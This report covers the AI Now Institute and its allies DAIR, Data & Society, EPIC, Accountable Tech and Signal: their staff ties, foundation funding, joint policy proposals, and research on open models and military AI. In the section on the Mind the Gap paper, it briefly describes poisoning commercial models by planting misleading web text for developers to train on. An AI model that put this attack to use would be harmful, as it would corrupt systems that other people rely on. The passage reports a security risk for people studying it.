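# The AI Now Institute and its allies: DAIR, Data and Society, EPIC, Accountable Tech and Signal

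## Who the organisations are and what links them

The AI Now Institute is a nonprofit policy research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that develop it. Five other organisations have ties to it: the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Accountable Tech, and Signal, the nonprofit that makes the encrypted messaging app of the same name. Some of these ties are close, while others depend on little more than one or two people.

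"Accountability groups" here means AI Now and these allies, which study and campaign against the harms AI already causes and the power of the companies that build it. Signal fits the term loosely, since its main business is an app. The "AI safety community" means the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is that very capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

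### The six organisations

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University (NYU) in 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, an account of the opening on 15 November, lists Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as founder and lead of Google's Open Research Group. Six NYU schools, from law to engineering, backed the institute. It also partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union to help direct its work towards the communities most affected by AI. The advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation.

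In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator for consumer protection and competition, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI. The AI Now Institute says that since mid-2022 it has operated as an independent organisation and taken no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. According to Holdings, a data site on nonprofits, AI Now Institute Inc. received its tax-exemption ruling in June 2025.

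Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are AI Now's co-executive directors. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist and Whittaker is chief advisor; Crawford is no longer on the team list. The board, which the institute announced in *AI Now Team Updates*, consists of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the law professor Veena Dubal. AI Now looks for moments when a law or regulation is open to change, supplies research and arguments, and campaigns with allies. In autumn 2026 it did this by testifying to the New York City Council and submitting a statement to Congress on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

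Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded DAIR in December 2021 and is its executive director; the sociologist Alex Hanna is director of research. Its staff and fellows work from North America, Europe and Africa, and DAIR wants research to start from the people a technology affects most. One fellow, Raesetje Sefala, uses satellite images to study the lasting effects of apartheid on the layout of South African towns. Other fellows came from gig work, including a former Amazon delivery driver and an organiser of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. DAIR says that AI can be beneficial, that its harms are preventable and that nobody should treat it as inevitable.

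Data & Society, an older research institute in a similar field, studies the social implications of data-centric technologies and automation. The researcher danah boyd founded it in 2014 with a gift from Microsoft, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits. Janet Haven was its executive director as of July 2026, according to the University of Washington's information school (UW iSchool, 2026). From 2022 to 2025 she served on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the executive branch (Data & Society, *Janet Haven*).

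EPIC, based in Washington and dating from 1994, is the oldest of the six and the most focused on law. EPIC (2026) describes its work as advocacy, research and litigation on privacy. Its staff bring cases on new privacy questions, obtain and publish government records about data collection, and advise lawmakers. According to its staff list, Alan Butler is executive director and president, and Calli Schroeder directs the programme on AI and human rights.

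Accountable Tech, founded in 2020 to campaign against large technology companies, no longer operates. It worked through what its *About Our Leadership* calls "legislation, regulation and direct advocacy", and its targets included surveillance-based advertising and Google's retention of sensitive data about people seeking abortions. On 14 August 2025 Accountable Tech (2025) announced on Bluesky that it was winding down, and two weeks later it posted its last thread. Nicole Gill, its co-founder and executive director, wrote in *A message from Accountable Tech* that the group would put its remaining effort into Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition it had already worked with. Its old leadership page is still online and still lists Gill in her post, which can make the group look as if it is still active.

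Signal differs from the other organisations because it makes software. The Signal Technology Foundation formed in 2018 to support the messaging app, with $50 million from Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp. Its mission is to protect free expression and secure communication through open-source privacy technology. Whittaker is Signal's president.

### People in more than one place

Whittaker's double role is the best-known link in the alliance. AI Now's profile of her lists her as president of Signal and chief advisor to AI Now, and as AI Now's co-founder and former faculty director. Kak, who runs AI Now day to day, is also on Signal's board. The Signal Technology Foundation lists five current board members, including Kak and Whittaker.

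The personal tie is strong, but an institutional tie is much harder to find. The foundation's account of its own work mentions no joint project with AI Now, no programme on AI policy and no AI Now text that Signal has signed as an organisation. When Whittaker signs or co-writes something about AI, it is safest to assume she does so on her own behalf, unless the text names Signal as a party.

Crawford has a loose connection to Data & Society. Her profile on its website, *Kate Crawford*, names her as a co-director of the Council for Big Data, Ethics & Society and lists a March 2018 lecture titled "AI Now" among related events. It gives her job titles at Microsoft Research, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and NYU, but no staff position at Data & Society. The profile is good evidence that the people who started AI Now moved in the same circle as Data & Society in the 2010s, but poor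 evidence of a link between the two organisations today.

EPIC gained a link to what remains of Accountable Tech in June 2026, when it added Zamaan Qureshi, co-founder of Design It For Us, and three others to its advisory board. Two of those three, Ashkan Soltani and Erie Meyer, are former chief technologists of the FTC, where Whittaker and Kak both served as senior advisors. Meyer held the job under Lina Khan, who chaired the commission from 2021 to early 2025. Having worked at the same agency is a weaker link than sitting on the same board, but it means several people around AI Now and EPIC know first-hand how the FTC works.

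### Gebru's exit from Google

Much of what the leaders of DAIR and AI Now have in common comes from their time at Google. Whittaker worked there for more than a decade and was a central organiser of the Google Walkout, a 2018 staff protest. Gebru joined that year, hoping to change the company from within, as she and Hanna recalled in an interview for *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* in Communications of the ACM. She co-led the Ethical AI team, where Hanna also worked.

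In late 2020 Gebru and Google fell out over a research paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text. Research on these models was central to Google's business. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out on 2 December. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her, while Google told employees that she had resigned, according to Outlook India's *Artificial Intelligence Researcher Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Sparks Ethics, Bias Concerns*. Her biography on DAIR's website says Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. The paper and the complaints about discrimination may both have played a part, though accounts tend to mention only one.

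By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised.

Hanna and Whittaker responded the same month in WIRED with *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020), which calls Gebru "our dear friend and colleague". They argued that the affair had exposed how a mostly white and male elite dominated AI research and how a handful of large companies controlled and paid for it. They thought research that a company paid for could not be free of its interests, however sincere its promises.

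Gebru launched DAIR exactly one year after leaving Google. DAIR's announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), presents the institute as a response to the need for places where researchers can set their own agenda, away from the influence of large technology companies. Hanna later joined as director of research, and at least two other DAIR staff had worked in Google's research arm.

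Friendship and shared experience are probably the firmest bond between DAIR and AI Now. AI Now's co-founder, not the institute itself, wrote the WIRED article with a colleague of Gebru's, but the two organisations share its conclusion. Gebru built DAIR to be independent of the industry, and some eighteen months after the article AI Now was operating on its own, without corporate donors. The article already contained the argument for refusing corporate donations, though it would go too far to say it caused AI Now to do so.

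### Money

AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society all depend largely on foundation grants, often from the same foundations. DAIR's launch announcement named four backers: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported $3.7 million in founding money and added a fifth backer, the Rockefeller Foundation. Rockefeller's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced its grant of nearly $200,000 the following March. Data & Society's *Funder List* also includes Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, with grants running between 2023 and 2026.

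The overlap has become more visible since October 2025, when ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give the public more say over AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names the founders. At least six of the ten were already on Data & Society's funder list: Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel.

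Humanity AI funding comes through a pooled fund and through "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes on its own account. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the fund's first grants, and MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announces MacArthur's first aligned grants. Ford and MacArthur, two of Humanity AI's founders, support DAIR separately (Ford Foundation, *General Support*; MacArthur Foundation, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*).

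| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | MacArthur Foundation | $2 million | Work on national security and AI |
| AI Now | Humanity AI pooled fund | $500,000 | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government; May 2026 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | $1.25 million | General support, January 2025 to September 2026 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | $800,000 | One year and ten months from 2025 |
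| DAIR | Humanity AI pooled fund | $500,000 | Connecting community-driven researchers; May 2026 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur Foundation | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
| Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America | Humanity AI pooled fund | $3 million | AI Civics, a public education programme that starts in libraries; May 2026 |

Sharing a funder gives these groups reasons to meet and perhaps to describe their work in similar words, but it does not show that they plan together. MacArthur is the clearest common funder, since it supports AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society. But these foundations also fund many other organisations. The round that gave $500,000 each to AI Now and DAIR gave the same amount to the Council on Foreign Relations and to the Partnership on AI, a forum that includes industry. MacArthur also gave $2 million to the Brookings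 Institution alongside its $2 million for AI Now. Data & Society's partner in AI Civics is a library organisation, not AI Now or DAIR.

The groups also differ over whose money they will take. AI Now bans all corporate donors. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) instead describes a test of whether a donor supports the institute's values of independence, integrity and equity, and its funder list includes the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab. AI Now says its funding is generally not earmarked for specific projects, but the foundations attach a subject to both of its grants in the table. This slightly qualifies its claim to be free from its funders, though attaching a subject is less than dictating findings, which AI Now says it does not allow.

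Signal started with money from a single technology fortune, Acton's, and has presented its refusal of venture capital as a way of putting users before profit. EPIC appears in none of the grants above, and it asks individual readers for donations in its press releases. Its link to AI Now is a policy framework, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which the two groups wrote with Accountable Tech and published in August 2023.

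## Policy proposals the groups wrote together

The accountability groups wrote four joint policy texts between October 2021 and May 2024. The first two were a submission on a public research cloud for AI and a brief on the European Union's AI Act. Zero Trust AI Governance followed, and then the Shadow Report, a response to a plan by US Senate leaders. AI Now helped write all four, and no ally helped write more than two.

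| Group | Research cloud, October 2021 | EU brief, April 2023 | Zero Trust, August 2023 | Shadow Report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Co-author | Two lead authors; signed as an institution | Co-author | Contributor |
| Data & Society | Co-author | Signed as an institution | Absent | One researcher signed as an individual |
| DAIR | Not yet founded | Two lead authors; signed as an institution | Absent | Absent |
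| EPIC | Absent | One employee signed as an individual | Co-author | Contributor |
| Accountable Tech | Absent | Absent | Co-author | Contributor |
| Signal | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### A public cloud for AI research

Under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource. The resource would give academics shared access to computing power and data that few universities could afford. The task force's twelve members included a vice president of Google Cloud, according to NSF.

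When the task force asked for public comment, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) advised it to recommend against building the resource. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker signed for AI Now, and Brittany Smith, then policy director, for Data & Society.

The groups argued that recent progress in AI had come from computing power and web data, and that a handful of companies held most of both. Nobody else could build comparable infrastructure in the short or medium term, they said, partly because the same companies supplied the software researchers used. The government would have to license its research cloud from them. The groups warned that this would send public money to companies the Biden administration wanted to rein in, and make academic science even more dependent on them. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Whittaker said that unless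 the government fundamentally changed the plan, it would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech".

Comments from the plan's own backers gave the submission some support on this point. John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), had told the journal Science that a government-built centre would be obsolete within a few years and that commercial cloud providers were doing the innovating.

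AI Now and Data & Society also objected to the kind of research the resource would favour. They wrote that very large models produced discriminatory outputs and used a lot of energy, and that nobody had worked out how to open government datasets to researchers without endangering privacy. They wanted a pause until that problem was solved. They distrusted talk of a technological cold war with China, which companies were using to argue against regulation.

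The two groups proposed spending the money on people instead. They wanted NSF's existing $220 million programme of AI research institutes to fund neglected fields, scholarships for underrepresented students, and fellowships in federal agencies for researchers who study AI's social effects. Communities harmed by AI systems would get public forums and a say in how agencies used such systems. NSF would also stop companies from co-funding its institutes.

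Supporters of the resource started from much the same complaint about corporate power. A few days after the submission, Ho, King and colleagues published a blueprint for it, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). According to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021), they wanted to combine public computing with commercial cloud services, using subsidies to get started quickly. Ho told Stanford HAI that AI research needed rebalancing towards long-term, academic and non-commercial work.

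The shortage they described is real. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Scholarships and public forums would do little to relieve this shortage. Even researchers who want to test a large model for discrimination need hardware to run it on.

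The government went ahead and opened a pilot in January 2024. In April, Myers West was still sceptical of its aims in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which university supercomputer centres in San Diego and Texas will run (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

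The 2021 forecast has proved about half right. NSF reports that Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure cloud credits, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, mostly computing on its own platform, and Amazon offered credits for at least 20 projects. So the resource does rely on large technology companies, and it gets academics used to their tools. But the companies contributed these services, so "subsidy" is a poor description of the pilot. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* put the expected federal share at about the same size as the private one. The Department of Energy also supplied time on its own supercomputer, Summit, so there was an alternative to renting from the companies.

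Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's existing shared systems between 2014 and 2023. This pattern, which the submission did not raise, makes it doubtful that the resource will "democratise" research as its supporters promised.

### The brief on the EU AI Act

In Europe, the debate about the underlying technology was over who should be responsible for it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act placed its main duties on "high-risk" AI and defined risk by use. Screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk. A general-purpose system, which other companies can adapt to many tasks, had no fixed use, so its developer largely avoided these duties.

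*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) argued that the law should cover these systems from development onwards. Its eight lead authors included DAIR's two leaders, Gebru and Hanna, and AI Now's two leaders, Kak and Myers West. The other four were an independent researcher and one person each from Mozilla, Yale and the AI company Hugging Face.

Their reasoning applies when, for example, one company trains a language model and a second adapts it to sort CVs. If the model has biases from its training text, the second company inherits them but usually cannot inspect that text or retrain the model. A law that regulates only the second company gives the duty to fix those biases to the company less able to do it, while the first company profits from the sale.

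The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had already proposed some duties for the original developers. But its version exempted those that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compared this to privacy notices, which rarely tell people much about what happens to their data. They also warned against relying on narrow benchmarks, and wanted researchers and civil society to have a say in how regulators test models.

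The brief came out while ChatGPT was in the news, but Myers West told Hendrix (2023) in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* that discussions had begun before ChatGPT launched. The lead authors wanted a law that covered more than chatbots. Myers West gave Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, as another example of general-purpose AI.

AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society all signed as institutions. EPIC did not, but its employee Ben Winters signed as an individual, and Whittaker signed as AI Now's chief advisor. Other individual signatories included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both organizations are part of the AI safety community, so people from that community agreed with AI Now and some of its allies that developers should have legal duties.

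The brief's main demand succeeded, at least in outline. The Act that the European Parliament passed in March 2024 included provisions on general-purpose AI, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes. It is harder to say how much credit the brief deserves, but it probably added support to a position that was already gaining ground. The Council had acted first, and Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) had already relayed the complaint that the draft put the costs of compliance on users. The brief's demand for wide consultation took longer to settle. After the Act passed, Partnership on AI was still pressing for expertise from many disciplines in the code of practice for general-purpose models.

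### Zero Trust AI Governance

Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* in August 2023, just before DEF CON, a large hacker conference. It was a response to self-regulation in the United States. The three groups wrote that industry leaders were calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private and releasing ever more powerful systems. The framework has three principles: enforce existing laws now, write simple bright-line rules, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful.

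The first principle needs no new legislation, because discrimination, consumer protection and competition laws already apply to AI. The groups wanted agencies to enforce those laws, and pointed to cases in which the FTC had forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. They also wanted the government to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not protect companies whose AI generates the harmful text.

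The second principle comes from a distrust of audits. The groups argued that complicated schemes look good on paper but give companies too much control over how regulators judge them. A bright-line rule forbids a practice outright, so an agency only has to show that a company did it. They would prohibit:

- emotion recognition, and the use of biometric data to infer someone's psychological state
- predictive policing
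- identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, for example with cameras in the street
- social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour
- decisions to hire, fire or manage anyone, contractors among them, that are fully automated.

They would also ban surveillance advertising and most secondary uses of personal data.

The boldest of the bright-line rules would bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, which most AI developers have to rent, and they also sell their own AI products. The groups compared the proposal to past rules that kept railways, banks and telephone companies out of businesses that relied on their networks. Google would have to give up either its cloud or its AI models, and the rule would presumably reach Microsoft's stake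 in OpenAI too. AI Now, which in 2021 had asked the government not to pay the cloud companies, now wanted to break them up.

The third principle moves the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show, before release and at every later stage, that a product does not do harm. Usually a regulator or an injured person has to show that it did. The groups took drug approval as their model. A drug company tests a compound on animals, applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people, runs three phases of trials and then applies again to sell the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved, and monitoring continues afterwards. The groups added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", since AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible.

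#### A hiring tool under the framework

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants from their CVs and a recorded interview. The bright-line rules apply while its engineers are still designing the software. They may not infer emotions from applicants' faces or collect any other biometric data, which removes much of the reason for recording the interview. In most cases they may not train the software on CVs submitted for a different purpose. They must also keep a person involved in the hiring decision.

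Before release, the company writes down the harms it can reasonably foresee and how it will reduce them. Sex discrimination would be an obvious one, since Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. The company also has to show that the software works as advertised, for instance that the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job. Regulators can demand more tests or changes. If they approve the product, a public version of the paperwork goes into a federal database.

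Once employers start using the software, applicants learn that an AI system is assessing them, roughly how it works and whether they can ask for a human instead. Each year, independent auditors with full access to the system and its data check its effects on civil rights and privacy. The company runs a complaints channel and reports serious risks quickly.

This would be a large change for a rejected applicant, who today may have to prove discrimination without seeing the software. But the framework does not define "fully automated", so an employer whose staff click "approve" on every ranking might satisfy the rule while changing very little.

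#### Can anyone prove a model harmless?

The main objections to the proposal also follow from the comparison with drugs. The groups say drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on research. Google could afford an approval process that cost even a fraction of that, but a start-up probably could not, so rules meant to discipline the largest companies might shield them from competition. The groups themselves complain that complex audit schemes overburden small businesses. Another objection is that patients would have to wait for a tool that spots early signs of disease, which is one of the groups' examples of a product that would need testing.

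The difficulty of proof seems to me more serious than the cost.

The FDA approves a drug for an intended use, but a general-purpose model has none. Four months earlier, Gebru and colleagues, including two leaders of AI Now, had written that there was no stable standard for evaluating such models, and that the models' tasks were too general for anyone to ensure that they work in every possible use. If that is right, no company could prove a large language model harmless, and the third principle, taken literally, would ban all such models.

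The framework partly answers this objection. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC would vary the tests by type of system and fit each company's duties to its place in the supply chain, which should spare some smaller firms. Their proposed ban on cloud providers owning AI would work against the incumbents. The detailed requirements are also weaker than the principle. Companies must identify "reasonably foreseeable harms" and propose ways to mitigate them where possible, which is a standard a company could meet. The framework leaves open how much remaining harm a regulator should accept, and whether a product's benefits can outweigh that harm, as they can for a drug. The burden of proof looks workable for a hiring tool, which has one use and a long history of discrimination law behind it, but it is still unclear what would count as passing for a general-purpose model.

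Congress did not take up the programme. Nine months later, when the three groups next wrote to Congress together, the Senate's leader had not brought any AI bills to the floor.

### The Shadow Report

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer promised in April 2023 to lead the effort on AI legislation. That autumn, he and three other senators held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". In May 2024 they released a roadmap that called for $32 billion of public money for AI research and development and largely left regulation for Senate committees to consider.

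Thirteen organisations replied to the roadmap within weeks in the Shadow Report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They objected to the make-up of the forums, where people from the technology industry were 41% of participants. They declined to analyse the roadmap in detail, calling it futile to engage with the product of such a process. Most participants came from outside the industry, as the organisations partly conceded. They held that academics, unions and civil society had attended but had little influence, a claim that participant numbers can't confirm or refute.

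The rest of the report resembles an annotated reading list. It sorts 206 resources into eleven issues: racial justice, immigration, accountability, labour, privacy, competition, consumers, democracy, industrial policy, poverty and climate change. It was meant to show that Congress already had the evidence it needed, much of it from before ChatGPT. Some demands are specific, such as suspending AI in policing and immigration enforcement until it meets essential safeguards. Others, such as giving workers a decision-making position on AI, would need a lot of work before anyone could vote on them.

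The contributors wanted enforceable law, and that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general law on AI.

Because the report had so many contributors, it does not always agree with what some of them had written before. The chapter on racial justice says that "we cannot reform AI" and calls for the break-up of technology monopolies. Under Zero Trust, however, a company could win approval for an AI system by showing that it was safe. AI Now, EPIC and Accountable Tech put their names to both texts, so they may not each endorse every sentence of the later one.

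The report lists AI Now, EPIC and Accountable Tech as contributors, so they helped produce it as organisations. A separate list of signatories has 18 entries for individuals and 22 for organisations, two of which are Georgetown's privacy centre under slightly different names. Meg Young, a researcher at Data & Society, signed as an individual, which does not commit her employer. Whittaker signed as chief advisor to AI Now, so the report is not evidence of Signal's position. Veena Dubal, who now sits on AI Now's board, signed with her university affiliation.

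DAIR is on neither list. The pages do not show whether it disagreed with the report, missed the deadline or was never invited. It had signed the EU brief as an institution only a year earlier, and the Shadow Report's reading list includes *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of facial analysis software that Gebru wrote with Joy Buolamwini. Friends of the Earth and the other contributors drew on her research, but that does not mean DAIR endorsed their demands.

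## Shared research and public campaigns

As well as joint policy texts, AI Now and some of its allies produced research, much of it about who besides a handful of companies can build AI. From 2025, AI Now also campaigned publicly on a larger scale than before.

### Open models and concentrated power

Many companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and then call the model open. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in November 2024, David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argued that the word misleads people. It comes from open-source software, where it has a fairly exact meaning: anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. A programmer can do all of that on a laptop, but running a large AI model usually takes far more computing power, and training one takes more still.

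The word also covers very different releases. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not the training data, and its licence restricts what people may do with them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, published weights, code and data together. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West accepted that a release like EleutherAI's is useful because outsiders can examine, reuse and adapt the model. But they also looked at what a developer needs to make a model from scratch.

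| Ingredient | What a developer can open | What stays concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, code and documentation | The money and staff to train the next one |
| Data | The training set, or a description of it | Data that companies collect from their own users |
| Labour | The instructions for people who label data and rate answers | The budget to hire those people in large numbers |
| Software frameworks | The code; the two main frameworks are already open source | Influence over the tools, which Meta and Google created |
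| Computing power | Very little | Advanced chips, mostly Nvidia's, and the large clouds |

So even a complete release mostly lets people adapt a model that someone else made. The company that released it may benefit, since outside developers learn its tools and it can add their improvements to its own products. The three authors concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They also warned that companies were using the word to influence regulation.

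Later research on shared ownership of AI supports them. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an open-weight release gives people a finished model but not the means to make another. Developers who provide good access to their models still tend to disclose little about the data, labour and computing used to build them.

The best reply from defenders of open models is that people can benefit from them without gaining any power over the industry. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members like being able to work offline, keep sensitive data at home and use a model that no company can suddenly change. The study calls this "autonomy under constraint", and a hospital or a law firm might want it for the same reasons.

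Some defenders go further and say open models create competitors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists lower barriers to entry among the benefits of open weights. OpenUK's *The Road to AI Impact Summit AI Openness Report* (2025) credits Meta's release of Llama 2 with enabling the Chinese company DeepSeek to build its R1 model at 20% of the usual cost. That gives Llama too much credit, because DeepSeek trained R1 on top of its own earlier model and probably gained more from Meta's published know-how than from the weights.

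The open-weight models of 2026 are a harder test for the Nature paper's argument than Llama was. The best come from Chinese companies rather than the American giants, and are only some months behind the leading closed models. Any cloud provider with enough chips can host them, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) cites research showing that this can make providers compete.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites findings that closed models still had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. Those figures predate the latest models. But training a leading open model still takes a lot of computing power, and the companies that do it, such as Alibaba, are large or have large backers. The Nature paper was right about who can produce a leading model and who earns most from it, but it understated how much a cheap, capable model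 is worth to everyone else.

### Commercial AI in war

On 22 October 2024, a month before the Nature article, the AI Now Institute announced *Mind the Gap*, a paper by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker on the risks of commercial AI in military use. Debate about AI and national security had concentrated on whether a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *Mind the Gap* argued that this focus distracted from armies' existing use of AI to gather intelligence, watch people and find targets.

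They argued that companies train general-purpose models on data containing a lot of information about identifiable people, and that nobody has a reliable way to stop this information from contributing to surveillance and targeting. Since the models are widely available, a hostile state could benefit too. They added that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack the military systems that rely on them. For example, someone might plant misleading text on the web and wait for a developer to train on it.

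They recommended separation, saying it may be necessary to keep both military systems and personal data away from commercial models. An army could separate its systems by building its own from data it controls. Separating personal data would be much harder, because companies would have to remove it from training sets that cover much of the internet. It is also unclear how much removing it would achieve. A model may have memorised someone's address, but armies that want to find people already have phone records and drone footage.

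Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote the *Joint statement on AI in warfare* with Amnesty International. The statement cites an NBC investigation which found that Anthropic's Claude was helping to support American and Israeli attacks on Iran. It calls on states to halt the use of AI in targeting. It also calls on companies to stop selling AI for that purpose, and to keep language models out of military decisions until there is genuine accountability and human control. Access Now stopped taking signatures on 22 June 2026, according to its *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare*.

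The signatories are 137 organisations and 165 individuals. AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, EPIC, Accountable Tech and Signal did not sign. Neither did Whittaker, Gebru, Kak, Myers West or Khlaaf, but Widder signed in a personal capacity.

*Mind the Gap* and the statement both express distrust of commercial models in war, but they call for different things. Khlaaf and her co-authors did not rule out military AI that an army keeps separate from commercial products. The statement calls for keeping AI out of targeting altogether and rejects the idea that a "human in the loop" or better guardrails would currently be enough. That difference may or may not explain why AI Now stayed away.

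### Essays for the India summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in early 2026, the latest in a series of international meetings on AI. The AI Now Institute warned beforehand that these summits gave civil society only a narrow opening. The previous summit, in France, had public-interest AI as an official theme, but the lasting news coverage was of President Macron boasting about French AI companies.

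AI Now responded with *Reframing Impact*, a series it produced with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and The Maybe. They interviewed twelve people about words that governments and companies often use at summits, such as "sovereignty" and "democratisation". AI Now's list of interviewees includes Naomi Klein on climate and Karen Hao on data, as well as Whittaker and Gebru. Alix Dunn of The Maybe, who later signed the warfare statement, interviewed Whittaker and Gebru.

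In the AI Now Institute interview *Open Source*, Whittaker applies the *Nature* argument to governments. She said that countries other than the United States and China are right to worry about depending on a few foreign companies, and that open-source AI sounds like a way out. She called this "narrative arbitrage" because AI companies use the good reputation of open-source software for something that works differently. A country that adopts an open model still needs data, labour and infrastructure, so politicians exaggerate when they present adopting one as independence.

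She did not reject open models as such. Signal uses one to find faces in photographs so users can blur them, which makes pictures of protests less useful to companies that collect faces for recognition software. The model is small and runs on the phone, so the photograph never leaves it. She said large language models were too big to run on a phone, so adding one to Signal would mean sending messages elsewhere for processing. The most capable models are too big, but Apple and Google already put small language models on phones. She also doubts that people want AI in a messaging app.

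Gebru objects to the goal of a general model, whether or not it is open. In the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, she criticised the idea of "one giant model for everything". Her main example was Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which doctors have used to transcribe patient notes. Older systems misheard words, she said, but Whisper sometimes invents whole passages. When one speaker mentioned a necklace, the transcript described a man with a "terror knife" who killed people. Gebru argued that engineers can make a tool safe only if they know what should go in and what should come out, which nobody knows for a chatbot.

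Gebru also thinks giant models do harm before anyone uses them. When Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, 55 of them African, investors told small African language companies that their work was now pointless. Gebru wants such companies, including Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP, which works on Ghanaian ones, to form a federation. They would share data and offer customers a single point of access, while each kept working on the languages it knows.

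Similarly, DAIR is building its own computing cluster because it does not want to rent from Amazon or Google. Gebru put the cost at a one-time $400,000, against almost $2 million a year for equivalent cloud services. At those prices, the cluster would pay for itself in under three months. Electricity, repairs and staff would lengthen that, and the cluster would save much less if it stood idle half the time.

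The cluster partly answers the Nature paper's pessimism about computing power. A research institute can afford to train a translator for one language, though not a frontier model. But nobody knows every useful task in advance. Large general models, for example, have become very good at programming, and they also translate, summarise and answer questions. Gebru's approach looks strongest where a task is narrow and mistakes have serious consequences, or where big companies have little good data.

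AI Now and its partners were disappointed by the summit itself. AI Now's *Beyond Impact Lingo* describes the summit's commitments as vague and mostly about getting more people to use AI, while new data centre investments were announced on the sidelines. Sumedha Deshmukh and Mila Samdub, who wrote the essay, recommended asking for evidence, tracing who owns the infrastructure, and forming coalitions so that small projects can bargain together.

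### Why AI Now turned to organising

AI Now had reached a similar conclusion about its own work in 2025, when it published *Artificial Power*, a report on the state of the industry. Kak, a co-author, said that AI Now had been "quite focused" on government policy. According to the institute, she had come to think that policy would fail unless people built power from below, and that AI had to matter to them as something that affected their lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there".

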